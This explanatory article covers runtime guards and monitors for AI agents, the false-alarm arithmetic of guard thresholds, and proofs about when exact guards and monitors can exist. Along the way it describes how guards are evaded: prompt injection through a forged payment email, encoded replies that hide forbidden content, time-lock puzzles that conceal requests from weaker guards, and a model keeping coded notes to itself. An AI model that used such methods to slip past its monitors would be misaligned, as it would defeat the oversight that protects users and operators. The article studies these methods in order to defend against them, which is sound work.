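# Safeguard layers that check a model's outputs as they return to it: design, guarantees and failures

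## What a safeguard layer is and where it sits

A safeguard layer is the set of checks that run outside an AI model while it is in use and can stop, reroute or report what it does. The model is usually a large language model, which produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Many companies now deploy these models as agents, systems in which the model's text can trigger actions such as searching a mailbox or paying an invoice. Developers train the models to follow rules, but training does not guarantee that they will, so operators add separate checkers. A guard is a checker that reads text and decides whether to pass or block it, and it may itself be a language model. A monitor watches an agent's actions as they happen and can stop the next one. Both apply a policy, the stated rule that defines which outputs or actions are forbidden.

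These checkers sit where a system's recursive outputs, meaning outputs that become inputs to a later step of the same system, return to the model. A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so chat software sends the whole conversation with every new message, including the model's own earlier replies. In an agent, the model writes a tool call, which is a structured request to run a program. The surrounding software, called the harness, runs the program and adds the result to the text the model receives next. Summaries are stored and returned to the model in later sessions. When several agents work together, one agent's message becomes another's prompt. A bad recursive output can affect every later step, but a second check has a chance to catch it when it returns as an input.

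### One request, check by check

Suppose an employee asks an office assistant to find a supplier's latest invoice, summarise it and email the summary to the accounts department.

The first check, an input guard, can run before the model does anything. It receives the employee's message and perhaps some details of the session. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes such a guard at the ride-hailing company Uber. The guard checks the message against a description of what the assistant is for and another of what it must reject, and the assistant starts work only after the verdict. OpenAI's guide for developers, *Guardrails and human review*, also allows the guard and the model to start together, which is faster, but the model may already have done some work when the verdict arrives. The invoice request is harmless, so the guard passes it, though nobody yet knows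 what the mailbox contains.

The model then writes one tool call to search the mailbox and, later, another to send the email. Here a checker can read the tool's name and its arguments, such as the recipient's address. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, an open format for writing a checker's rules, gives the example of an email agent that must not write to outsiders. A short program inspects the address and returns a denial before the email tool runs. Often the right verdict depends on what came earlier. In another of Microsoft's examples, a credential for the messaging service Slack is fine for posting a meeting summary but dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. A rule can take that into account only if the harness supplies the history, because each evaluation in Microsoft's design uses only the snapshot it receives. In *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026), the checker itself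 keeps a record of the session and looks for seven dangerous sequences whose steps can each look harmless.

The search returns the invoice, which someone outside the firm wrote. Microsoft places a check on tool output "before it re-enters the model context". *EffGen* (2026) describes a framework for agents built on small language models. The framework has a hook at the same point, where a guard strips personal data and other sensitive fields from the result.

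Next the model writes its summary, which the user expects to see as it is written. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two ways to check streamed text. The service can hold back each chunk until the guard has scanned it, or it can show chunks immediately, scan them in the background and cut off the rest if the scan finds a violation. Background scanning adds no delay, but the user may already have read the forbidden part, and AWS cannot mask personal data in that mode. In either mode, a reply in code words can look harmless to a guard that sees only the reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses an exchange classifier, which judges the output together with the prompt that produced it, and runs it on batches of tokens while the model is still writing.

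Finally, the assistant saves a note about the supplier for next month. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, counts memory among the inputs that guards should validate, alongside user messages and tool results, so the check happens when the note is read. None of the eight check points in Microsoft's specification is specific to writing to memory. If the agent saves notes through a tool, the check on tool calls covers the note. Otherwise, a guard can first check the note in a later session, by inspecting the full context on its way to the model.

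### Stretches of the loop without a check

A system can have guards and still leave parts of this loop unchecked. In OpenAI's software kit for agents, input guards run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guards run only for the agent that produces the final answer. Neither checks a message between two agents in the middle, and OpenAI advises developers to put a check beside the tool that has the side effect. In Foundry, a Microsoft service for building agents, an agent's settings completely override those of its model. In Microsoft's example, an agent's settings cover violent content in user messages and final answers but leave out tool calls and their results, so Foundry does not scan the calls or the results, whatever the model's settings. Uber's guard does not inspect intermediate actions either.

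Other gaps come from where the control sits. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) listed 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect and worked out which ones a control can check from each of several positions. The simplest gateway, a relay between the harness and tools that it reaches over the network, checks one route, and the harness's own permission system checks five. A monitor in the kernel, the core of the operating system, could check 13, but it receives file paths and network addresses without the name of the tool or the session, and it also picks up unrelated programs. Five routes cannot be checked from any position outside the kernel, including a program that keeps running after the tool call that started it has ended. Adding a gateway to a harness check therefore gives the operator more detail about the same actions but covers no additional routes.

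They then ran 15 fixed actions through real products and compared each product's log with an independent record from the kernel. The actions exercised only four of the 15 routes. Those results agreed with the analysis, but the rest of the map is analysis alone. The kernel test is a reason not to read 13 as an achievement. ActPlane, the kernel control they installed, checked and allowed six actions and killed one. The other eight, including all seven tool calls, bypassed it because a kernel control checks only the events its developers have attached a hook to.

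### What can follow a flag

A guard raises a flag when something looks forbidden. The simplest response is to block it by refusing the request, withholding the output or not calling the tool. When the text is recursive, the harness also needs a rule for what replaces the blocked passage in the history, because the model will read the replacement at the next step.

A safeguard layer that rewrites content can let the task continue. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enhances generative AI application safety with new capabilities* describes a mode that replaces names and email addresses with standard tags and lets the rest of the request proceed. NVIDIA's *NeMo Guardrails* describes a check that can reject or alter a retrieved passage before the model receives it. Yang's system proposes a safer version of a dangerous command. Google Cloud's *Guardrails* lets the operator choose a fixed reply,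 a handoff to another agent or a newly generated response, though the new response is also model output and may need checking.

A provider can also reroute the request to a weaker model, which should give a malicious user less help. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* names GPT-5.2 as the fallback for requests that its detectors associate with cyberattacks, and Anthropic reroutes some biology requests away from its model Claude Fable 5.

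A safeguard layer can also alert a person. When a tool call needs approval in OpenAI's kit, the software records an interruption instead of running the call, saves the state of the task and waits. Once a person or another program approves or rejects the call, the task resumes from the saved state, even if that is hours later. OpenAI may also temporarily limit an account's access to a model while it reviews suspicious activity. The mildest response is to record the event in a log. AWS offers a monitor mode that does this, so an operator can learn how often a policy would fire before enforcing it.

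Operators must decide in advance what happens when the checker breaks down. If a timeout counts as a pass, anyone who can cause a timeout can bypass the check. AgentTrust sends the action to review when it can't reach its judging model, and OpenAI advises developers of cybersecurity agents to deny the action if the review does not arrive.

### How a check differs from a trained refusal

Refusal training adjusts a model's parameters so that the model itself is likely to refuse forbidden requests. A runtime check leaves the parameters unchanged and acts on the text or actions the model produces. OpenAI uses both for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as requests to steal credentials, and also runs automated classifiers.

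Because the guard is separate from the main model, an operator can change its policy without retraining the model, and the guard still checks the output when a prompt overcomes the model's training. Instructions in the system prompt, the operator's standing text at the start of a conversation, lack this separation. As Microsoft points out, the model receives them in the same stream as user input, tool results and possibly an attacker's text, so nothing enforces them.

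SE-ML's engineering guide *Apply Layered Guardrails to ML System Behaviour* recommends several independent checks, so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. Independence is hard to achieve when a check is itself a language model, because it processes much of the same text as the model it guards and may have been trained on similar data. Wording that misleads one may well mislead the other.

### Two senses of integrity

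Integrity, the property a safeguard layer is supposed to preserve, has two senses. In one sense, a system has integrity when its outputs and actions stay within its stated rules. A ride-booking assistant that gives medical advice, an example from Pal and colleagues, has lost integrity in this sense even if nobody changed its instructions.

The other sense is that no unauthorised source has changed the system's instructions or data. For example, if the supplier's invoice is a forgery with a thief's bank account on it, the assistant might copy the account number into its notes and use it to prepare the next month's payment. The money would then go to the thief, even though the assistant followed every rule about tone, topic and permitted tools.

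A guard that compares text with a policy catches tampering only when the result violates the policy. Pal and colleagues accept this limit. They exclude poisoned documents and memories from the attacks they test, but add that their output guard may still block a bad final response. To catch the altered account number, a system needs some record of where it came from. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) accordingly calls for checks on tool arguments, the state of the task and downstream effects, as well as on input and output text.

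### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

A miss is a forbidden output that the guard lets through. A false alarm is a permitted output that the guard flags, whether the flag blocks the output or has a milder consequence. Most guards built on machine learning give each output a score and flag everything that scores at or above a threshold the operator sets.

A guard might give five forbidden outputs scores of 0.35, 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.97, and three permitted ones scores of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.70. If it flags every output that scores above 0.75, it misses two forbidden outputs and raises no false alarms. A threshold of 0.55 gives one of each error, and a threshold of 0.32 gives no misses and two false alarms. Lowering the threshold can only add flags, so it never increases misses or reduces false alarms. No threshold eliminates both errors here, because the two groups of scores overlap.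 Eliminating both would take a better guard that separates the two groups.

One error rate alone is weak evidence that a guard works, because a guard that rejected everything would have a false-approved rate of 0%. Pal and colleagues report that their guard cut this rate to 4.7%, from 25.0% for a general-purpose language model doing the same job. Their result is stronger evidence because overall accuracy on their test set also rose, from 85.7% to 95.9%. Developers often decide first how many flags they can tolerate, then accept the misses that result. For example, Cunningham and colleagues set one guard's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations.

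### Why most flags can be wrong

Harmful requests are rare in ordinary traffic, so most of a guard's flags can be false alarms even when it flags very few harmless exchanges. If 100 of 1,000,000 exchanges are harmful, a guard that catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.05% of the harmless ones will flag 95 harmful exchanges and about 500 harmless ones. Only about 16% of its roughly 595 flags would be correct.

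In general, if p is the share of exchanges that are harmful, d the share of those that the guard catches and f the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is pd / (pd + (1 − p)f). With the same guard and different traffic, the result changes completely:

| Harmful exchanges per million | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 10 | about 500 | 2% |
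| 100 | 95 | about 500 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 950 | about 500 | 66% |
| 500,000 | 475,000 | 250 | 99.9% |

The last row resembles a test set deliberately built so that half its examples are harmful. This guard would look almost perfect on such a set. The rates in the example are illustrative, though 0.05% is realistic. Cunningham and colleagues report that their system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, including both correct flags and false alarms.

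Whether 16% is acceptable depends on what happens to flagged exchanges. A reviewer can read all 595 and pick out the 95 that were flagged correctly. Automatic blocking turns away 500 people with legitimate requests, while rerouting gives them a weaker answer. False alarms are a bigger problem for agents, because a single task may pass through many checks. If a task involves 200 checks, each with an independent 0.05% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9995^200, or about 9.5%. An operator who stops the task at every flag would then interrupt nearly one harmless task in ten.

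## Proofs about judging text: when a perfect guard can exist

A better guard can reduce both misses and false alarms, but the policy largely determines whether any guard could eliminate both. For some policies, a short program can give the right verdict on every possible text, but for others no program can, however much computing power or training data it has.

In the preprint *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove when a perfect guard can and cannot exist. They acknowledge that several of their theorems are close to known ones. The central proof is short enough to check by hand.

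### The model and the theorem

A generator is a program that stands for the language model. It takes a prompt and a seed (a string that fixes all the random choices) and returns a finite string. The generator is full if every finite string is the output for some prompt and seed. A policy is the set of forbidden strings. A guard here is a program that takes a prompt and an output and always returns a verdict.

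A guard is sound if it has no misses, permissive if it has no false alarms, and exact if it has neither. Blocking everything is an easy way to make a guard sound, and passing everything is an easy way to make it permissive. A policy is decidable if some algorithm can correctly determine, in a finite number of steps, whether the policy forbids any given string. The definition doesn't limit how long the algorithm takes.

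By Theorem 1, an exact guard exists for a full generator if and only if the policy is decidable. The "if" direction is immediate because any algorithm that decides the policy can serve as the guard.

For the other direction, suppose an exact guard exists. We can use it to decide whether a string w is forbidden. The guard also needs a prompt, and its verdict is guaranteed only for outputs that the generator can produce from that prompt. So we go through all pairs of prompt and seed, running the generator on each, until one produces w. The search must end because the generator is full. We then give the guard that prompt and w, and read its verdict. This works for every string, so the policy is decidable.

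If the policy is undecidable, every guard gives the wrong verdict on infinitely many strings. If a guard were wrong on only finitely many, a list of exceptions could correct those verdicts, and the corrected guard would decide the policy, which is impossible. This holds even if nobody knows which strings to list, because undecidability means that no such algorithm exists, not just that none is known. A sound guard has no misses, so its errors are all false alarms, while a permissive guard's errors are all misses.

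Randomness does not help, which matters because many guards are language models that sample their answers. If a randomised guard were right more than half the time on every output, one could build an exact guard by working through all its possible sequences of coin tosses and taking the majority verdict. No exact guard exists for an undecidable policy, so every randomised guard for such a policy is wrong with probability at least one half on some output.

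Replacing the guard with a perfectly trained model has a similar drawback. Amer and colleagues prove that for some undecidable policies, including the two described below, a generator that emits only permitted strings must leave out infinitely many permitted strings.

### Banned phrases, arithmetic and programs

A policy that bans a list of phrases is decidable, because a program can read the text once, character by character, and block it if a listed phrase appears. The same kind of program can enforce rules that depend on a little context, such as forbidding a word unless a particular second word follows it. An exact guard for such a policy checks only wording, so it permits any paraphrase that isn't on the list.

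A policy that forbids false statements of arithmetic and permits true ones is undecidable if the statements can use addition, multiplication and phrases such as "for every number". Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no program can list all the true statements without also listing some false ones. An exact guard would make this possible, because a program could generate every statement in turn and print only those that the guard passes. The policy becomes decidable if the statements can use addition but not multiplication.

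Suppose the third policy forbids any program that deletes the user's files when run. The proof that no exact guard exists uses the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this correctly for every program.

For any program M, we can write a program P that first runs M without touching anything else and then, if M finishes, deletes the files. If M runs forever, P never reaches the deletion and does no harm, so P is forbidden exactly when M halts. Turning M into P is mechanical, so anyone with an exact guard could determine whether M halts by running the guard on P. No algorithm can do this for every M, so no exact guard exists.

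For example, suppose M searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stops when it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture holds that no such number exists, so we could infer from the correct verdict on P whether the conjecture is true. A guard might happen to give the correct verdict on this program, but an exact guard would have to do so for every M.

Deleting files is only one example. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, covers any policy that judges programs only by the results they return, as long as it forbids some programs and permits others. Amer and colleagues adapt it to the actions a program performs, because a program can do damage without ever returning a result. Their version also shows that running a harmful program for long enough will reveal the harm, but no general test can establish that a program that has done no harm so far never will.

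Some restrictions make the problem decidable. If the policy forbids deletions only within a program's first million steps, the guard can run the program in isolation for a million steps and check whether it deletes anything. The same approach works if every program the model writes must stop within a number of steps that can be calculated from its text. Restricting the format of the code doesn't help if the programs can still compute the same things. A monitor that intercepts deletions when the program attempts them does not need to predict them.

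Amer and colleagues extend the argument to messages that lead a recipient to do something harmful, but only for a recipient that can receive any program as a message and carry it out exactly, with unlimited time and memory. People are not known to meet this condition, and an agent doesn't meet it just because it reads documents. Amer and colleagues say that their result is not a theorem about persuasion.

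### Limited length and ordinary traffic

Deployed models stop at a maximum length, so their generators are not full and Theorem 1 does not directly apply. They have finitely many possible outputs, so a guard that checks each output against a complete list of forbidden ones is exact. Such a list exists mathematically, but nobody could write it down, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5000 sequences of length 1,000.

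For an undecidable policy, no single algorithm can take any length limit and produce the exact guard for that limit, because anyone could use it to decide the policy for strings of every length. As Amer and colleagues note, this does not show that an exact guard for one particular system is unavailable, or even computationally demanding.

A guard can make errors on infinitely many strings and still have a low error rate, because those strings may almost never occur. For any probability distribution over outputs and any small tolerance δ, some finite set of outputs has a total probability above 1 − δ. A guard that passes the permitted members of that set and blocks everything else never passes a forbidden output, and the probability that it wrongly blocks an output is below δ.

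Suppose 10,000 standard replies make up 99.9% of what a helpdesk assistant writes, and staff have correctly sorted them into permitted and forbidden. A guard that passes only the permitted replies never lets a forbidden one through, and it wrongly blocks at most 0.1% of outputs. It blocks infinitely many harmless strings, but the assistant rarely produces any of them.

This method is much less promising for a general assistant, because long replies rarely repeat and the set would be far too large for anyone to review. Software can't always do the reviewing either. An algorithm that sorted every finite set correctly could be given one string at a time and would then decide the policy, which is impossible if the policy is undecidable. Practical guards instead generalise from examples, and their error rates can only be found by measurement.

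### Loss when an adversary chooses the outputs

A guard's average performance on ordinary traffic does not reliably predict how it performs when a user is looking for its mistakes. Amer and colleagues give a lower bound on the expected loss. Let α be the share of uses that come from an adversary, σ the probability that such a use gets a forbidden output past the guard, and λ the minimum loss from such an output. If no use has a negative loss, the expected loss per use is at least α × σ × λ.

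Suppose a service handles a million requests, 100 of them from attackers. If 5% of the attacks succeed and each success costs at least $1 million, the expected loss is at least $5 million. Yet the expected number of successful attacks is only five in a million requests, too few to have a visible effect on the guard's overall accuracy. Other invented figures show how much each quantity matters:

| Adversarial uses per million | Success rate | Least cost of a success | Expected loss per million uses |
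|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | $1 million | at least $100,000 |
| 100 | 5% | $1 million | at least $5 million |
| 100 | 80% | $1 million | at least $80 million |
| 1 | 5% | $10 billion | at least $500 million |

An operator could move from the second row to the third without any change to the guard. If one attacker publishes a jailbreak, others can copy it, and the success rate rises while the guard's accuracy on ordinary traffic stays the same. In the last row, attackers are a hundred times rarer than in the second, but the loss is a hundred times larger because a single success does so much damage.

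The bound also applies when the policy is decidable but the guard is imperfect. Anyone who uses it has to estimate its three quantities. The success rate is the hardest to estimate, because a guard that has defeated every attacker so far may still fail against the next one. If a policy forbids infinitely many strings and the generator is full, no algorithm can determine from the code whether an arbitrary guard is sound. A developer may still be able to prove that a particular guard is sound, and the proof is trivial for a guard that blocks everything.

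Amer and colleagues therefore recommend that rules about meaning or effect specify a tolerated error rate and the kinds of use and adversary it applies to. A rule that a system must "never" produce harmful advice gives an engineer nothing to measure. They also warn against treating false alarms as the safe kind of error, because a blocked reply might have contained a warning or a remedy. This is an ethical argument that the theorem does not directly support, because the theorem counts wrongly blocked strings without showing that any of them are valuable.

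### Codes and harmless parts

Theorem 1 treats a policy as a fixed set of strings, but in practice what a string reveals can depend on who receives it. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) uses this fact to derive an impossibility result that holds even when outputs have a maximum length.

The proof assumes that the model can apply any reversible code a user describes, and that a policy about meaning must treat a forbidden message and its encoded form alike if the recipient can decode it. Suppose the policy permits the sentence "The train leaves at noon" and forbids a sentence that reveals a password. A user could tell the model to use a code that swaps the two. The model would then write the sentence about the train, and the user would learn the password. A guard that sees only the output can't tell whether the code is in use, so it would have to block the sentence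 about the train. The same argument applies to any other permitted sentence, so the policy must forbid everything or permit everything.

Exact guards can still exist for outputs of limited length. Amer and colleagues point out that their policy is a fixed set of strings, while the policy in this argument depends on what the recipient can decode.

The proof allows any code, including codes of little use to an attacker. Whoever writes the code for the password must already know the sentence that contains it. Glukhov and colleagues concede that attackers usually don't know in advance which outputs the guard permits, and would need an encryption method that works on any text. Ordinary encryption produces text that looks like nonsense. A guard can block text it can't read, but it would then also block some legitimate encoded data.

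The assumption about the model's abilities is becoming easier to satisfy. In 2023, Glukhov and colleagues noted that language models made mistakes when transforming text, but that a model with a code interpreter might not. The peer-reviewed version, *Position* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), includes an example in which GPT-4-turbo, an OpenAI model, returned unsafe replies in encrypted form and other models did not recognise them as harmful. One example doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that the weakness can occur with an existing model.

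A guard that also reads the prompt may see the instructions for the code, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that their strict result does not cover such a guard. This is a good reason to use an exchange classifier. In a long-running system, however, the user may have described the code many turns earlier or in a saved note, so the classifier would need that text too.

Even with an exact guard, a user can combine a series of permitted outputs into something forbidden. Glukhov and colleagues give the example of ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for the key. Each of its functions can be ordinary and useful on its own. A user who knows how they fit together could request them in separate conversations and end up with the whole program, even if the guard judged every reply correctly. Amer and colleagues leave this problem outside their analysis, so the exact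 guard of Theorem 1 gives no protection against it.

Even a model with only two permitted replies could reveal a forbidden text if one reply stood for 0 and the other for 1. At eight bits per character and one bit per conversation, a text of 3,000 characters would take 24,000 conversations, and an operator who limits or watches account activity would have a good chance of noticing. A user who asks for larger pieces can make fewer requests but needs more knowledge to assemble them. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the practical danger is therefore hard to assess except case by case.

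When outputs return to the system, the user may not need to assemble them. An agent can write one function per step and save them all to the same file, and Glukhov and colleagues observe that a tool such as an email service might combine permitted outputs into a harmful action. A checker that keeps the session's history, like AgentTrust, can recognise some of these combinations, but it can't connect pieces that the user collected in sessions it didn't check.

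Glukhov and colleagues conclude that operators should treat this as a computer security problem and control which data and tools each source of text can access. They also consider a model restricted to inputs and outputs the provider has approved in advance. The provider could in principle check every combination, but the model would then be little more than a large lookup table.

### Guards weaker than the model

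Even when an exact guard exists, it may need too much computing time to be practical. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) studies guards that run much faster than the models they check. This is normal, because a guard as large as its model would add delay and cost to every request. The paper's example is Meta's Llama Guard 4, which has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest commercial models.

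Their main result relies on time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic tool from 1996. A sender can quickly hide a message in such a puzzle, but anyone who wants to open it must carry out a long series of steps. Each step depends on the one before, so adding more computers does not help. In the original design, the solver repeatedly squares a number and keeps the remainder after dividing by a product of two large primes. Nobody has proved that there is no shortcut, but cryptographers have long experience with the problem and believe there is none.

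Given that assumption, Ball and colleagues prove that for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a model and a way to write harmful prompts for it that no guard running much faster than the model can distinguish from the harmless ones. Each harmful prompt hides its request in a puzzle that the model has time to solve, but the guard does not. The model then carries out the request. Such a guard could still block the harmful prompts, but only by blocking harmless ones at nearly the same rate. The attacker needs no secret agreement with the model.

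*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, defines "much faster" in its formal proof to mean that the guard's running time is below a fixed fractional power of the model's. If that power were one half and the model took a million steps, the proof would cover only guards that took well under a thousand. A guard with a tenth or a hundredth of its model's parameters does not obviously fall in that range. The proof also concerns what happens as the puzzles grow, and does not give a size at which a particular commercial guard must fail.

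The model in the proof is also artificial, because Ball and colleagues design it to find and open the puzzles. They argue that a single counterexample is enough to refute the general claim, because a regulator that wants one external filter for every company's models needs it to work on all of them, including any that a developer has built to defeat it. This argument is persuasive when an outside auditor has to check a developer it doesn't trust, but much weaker when an operator has trained its own model and only needs a guard for that one.

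Ball and colleagues add that weaknesses that seemed artificial have turned out to be real before. In 2016, attackers stole more than $60 million from programs on Ethereum, a blockchain platform, through a kind of flaw that had once seemed only theoretical. This is a reason to look for models with this weakness, but it is not evidence that any exist.

The earlier version also covers a model that cooperates with the attacker. If the two share a secret key, the guard fails even with far more computing time, including any amount that grows polynomially with the key's length. This result also needs a weaker assumption, which is only that some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse. In a system that rereads its own outputs, a model that wrote coded notes to itself would have the key when writing and when reading, so a guard between the two steps could face the same difficulty. This proof,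 too, shows only that such a model could exist and gives no reason to expect ordinary training to produce one.

Rewriting suspicious prompts instead of rejecting them does not remove the problem. Ball and colleagues link this case to watermarks, hidden signals that identify a text as a particular model's work. If a watermark can survive a certain class of edits, an attacker can hide a harmful request that survives the same edits.

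Their result for outputs is stronger in one respect, because it holds even if the guard has more computing time than the model. For any model, they construct a second one whose outputs no efficient guard can distinguish from the first model's, but which count as harmful under a specially chosen measure of harm. Neither the model nor the guard has access to this measure, and computing it may take far longer than either could run. The measure represents consequences that appear only later. Ball and colleagues' example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients.

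The theorem therefore applies only where harm is very hard to recognise from the text. It does not imply that a guard must miss a plainly written recipe for a weapon, and Ball and colleagues note that output guards are trivial to build when harm is easy to judge. The theorem is more relevant to long plans, or to code whose effects depend on how other systems use it.

Ball and colleagues conclude that safety can't come from filters that have no access to the model's internals, and that government auditors should be able to inspect its weights. A running system could use such access through a probe, a small classifier that reads the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Glukhov and colleagues doubt that probes would provide guarantees, because internal signals are at best a proxy for what the text means and an attacker may be able to fool the probe too. The two positions are compatible,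 because Ball and colleagues prove that fast guards without access can fail in the worst case but do not prove that guards with access would succeed.

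## Proofs about actions and data: where exact enforcement is possible

Unlike a guard, a monitor doesn't have to judge a program before it runs. It can let the Goldbach program search and intervene only if the program tries to delete the files. If the search goes on forever, the monitor correctly never intervenes.

### When a monitor can be exact

Amer and colleagues describe a running program by its trace, the sequence of actions it has taken so far. The actions come from a finite list, such as commands to a device or calls to the operating system. A trace policy is a set of forbidden traces. The set never includes the empty trace, so a program that has done nothing has broken no rule. If a trace is forbidden, every longer trace that begins with it is also forbidden, which means no later action can undo a violation.

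Before each action, the monitor receives the trace so far with the proposed action appended. It then allows the action or stops the program. An exact monitor stops the program if and only if the action would make the trace forbidden.

An exact monitor exists if and only if the trace policy is decidable (Theorem 2). If some algorithm decides the policy, the monitor can run it before every action. Conversely, suppose we have an exact monitor and want to know whether the policy forbids a trace. We give the monitor the first action, then the first two, and so on to the end. If it allows every step, the trace is permitted; otherwise it is forbidden. This works for every trace, so the policy is decidable. Under an undecidable policy, a monitor with no misses prevents infinitely many permitted traces, and a monitor with no false alarms allows infinitely many forbidden ones.

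This is the same condition that Theorem 1 sets for guards. Monitors have the advantage because many useful policies about actions are decidable even when the matching policy about program text is not. The simplest is a list of harmful actions, where the monitor stops the program if its next action is on the list. Such a monitor is exact if someone has listed the harmful actions, the monitor observes every action, and it can stop each one before it takes effect. Amer and colleagues therefore prefer to check each action where it leaves the system, instead of trying to predict harm from the agent's text.

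The advantage disappears when the harm lies in the text that an action delivers. Suppose a policy forbids emails that contain a false statement of arithmetic. The monitor can block any email, but it must first determine whether the statement is false, and no algorithm can do that for every statement. Amer and colleagues prove the general case: an exact monitor for deliveries would give an algorithm for deciding whether text violates the underlying policy. A program that only writes files can raise the same problem, because the harm may be in what it writes. If the damage comes from something the recipient does later, a monitor at that point can still be exact. For example, a monitor on the recipient's computer can stop an emailed program from deleting files without anyone having judged the email.

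When an agent makes a payment call, a short rule can check the recipient and amount. But a call that runs a shell command, a line of text that the operating system executes, contains a small program, so a checker that sees only the call has to judge text again. Yang's AgentTrust applies 170 rules to many kinds of calls, including shell commands. Its verdicts matched the expected ones in 95.0% of the 300 scenarios in Yang's own benchmark. That accuracy may be useful, but it is a measured rate, and Theorem 2 gives no guarantee for a checker that interprets commands.

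### Which rules a monitor can enforce

The theory behind this goes back to 2000, when Schneider proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* that a mechanism that can only watch a system run and terminate it can enforce only safety properties. In this technical sense, a safety property is a rule whose every violation occurs at some finite point and cannot be repaired by later events. Firewalls and most operating-system protections are mechanisms of this kind.

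A ban on sending messages after reading a file is a safety property, and a monitor can enforce it by tracking only whether the program has read a file. The Slack credential that becomes dangerous once an agent has read a confidential document needs the same kind of rule. However, no monitor of this type can guarantee that a customer who pays will receive the service. It can prevent the seller from doing anything else after taking the money, but the seller can still stop without providing it. Amer and colleagues note that monitors able to insert or suppress actions can enforce more policies.

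Even some safety properties can't be enforced. A violation of the rule that nobody may wait more than ten seconds for a resource occurs at a definite moment, but a monitor can't stop the clock. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) separates the actions a monitor can stop from those it can only observe. A policy is enforceable only if every violation occurs at an action the monitor can stop. In the paper's example, a monitor can enforce a rule against logging in for three time units after a failure, because it can refuse the login, but it can't enforce a rule that every request must lead to a delivery within three time units. For policies that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can check, the paper also gives a procedure that determines whether a suitable monitor exists and, if so, builds it.

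For an email assistant, this means the monitor does not have to be able to keep a malicious message from arriving, as long as it can stop the payment the message is meant to cause. Schneider showed that several monitors running together enforce all of their policies, so an operator can write several short rules instead of one long one.

Rules about influence are harder to enforce because whether a secret influenced a message depends on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different, and a monitor observes only one run. Schneider concluded that no monitor can exactly enforce the rule that one piece of data must not influence another. A monitor can enforce a stricter rule that prevents the forbidden influence but also stops some harmless runs.

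### Labels that record where data came from

Integrity, in the sense of freedom from tampering, depends on what influenced the agent's action. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into data that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page, hoping the agent will follow them. Nobody can reliably tell from the agent's next action whether the email caused it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) therefore presents FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that tracks the origin of data by attaching labels to everything the agent processes.

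An integrity label marks data as trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and anything derived from both is untrusted. In symbols, T ⊔ U = U, where ⊔ combines two labels. A confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dev may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a text that draws on both.

Costa and colleagues can't trace exactly which parts of the input influenced a language model's output, so they give the output the combined label of everything the model received. This is deliberately cautious, because one untrusted sentence makes the whole output untrusted even if the model ignored it. A consequential action, such as a payment, may proceed only if its label is trusted. The software compares labels without interpreting the text, so this policy is decidable and Theorem 2 allows an exact monitor for it.

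### One payment, step by step

Suppose a user tells an assistant, "Read Dana's email about dinner and pay her £40." An attacker sent the email in Dana's name and included an instruction to pay £2,000 to another account.

The user's request is trusted, so the context (all the text the model has received so far) starts as trusted. The model calls the email tool to read the email, and the tool returns the body with the label U.

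In the simplest design, the harness adds the body to the model's context. This makes the context untrusted, along with every tool call the model writes afterwards. If the model follows the attacker's instructions and requests the £2,000 payment, the monitor refuses it. But the monitor also refuses the £40 payment that the user asked for, because that request comes from the same untrusted context.

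FIDES avoids this by hiding the email from the model that plans the actions. Before the software adds a tool result to the context, it compares the result's label with the context's. Adding this email would make a trusted context untrusted, so the software stores the body in memory and gives the planning model only a variable name that stands for it. The planning model never reads the attacker's instruction, but it can still request the £40 payment, and the monitor allows it.

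If the user also wants the email summarised for a colleague, the planning model can pass the variable to a second language model that has no tools. This isolated model reads the email and stores its summary in another variable, which is also untrusted. The planning model can then send the summary without reading it, as long as the rule for sending messages requires a trusted recipient but not a trusted body. An attacker can still affect the summary. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the isolated model return an empty summary.

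In 2023, Simon Willison called this division between two models the Dual LLM pattern. CaMeL, a system proposed by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues in 2025, also uses it, and its planner writes the plan as code. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a CaMeL plan cannot depend on what the tools return while it runs. CaMeL can therefore pay Dana £40, but it can't read her email first to decide whether to pay.

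FIDES makes some of these decisions possible. Suppose the user says, "If Dana's email confirms that she paid the restaurant, pay her £40." The planning model can send the question to the isolated model, and the software restricts the answer to yes or no. The answer is still untrusted, but its label records that it contains only one bit of information. The operator can write a rule that lets a payment depend on such an answer. A malicious email could then trigger or prevent the £40 payment, but it couldn't change the amount or the recipient. The planning model can instead open the variable and read the whole email, but this makes its context untrusted and blocks later payments.

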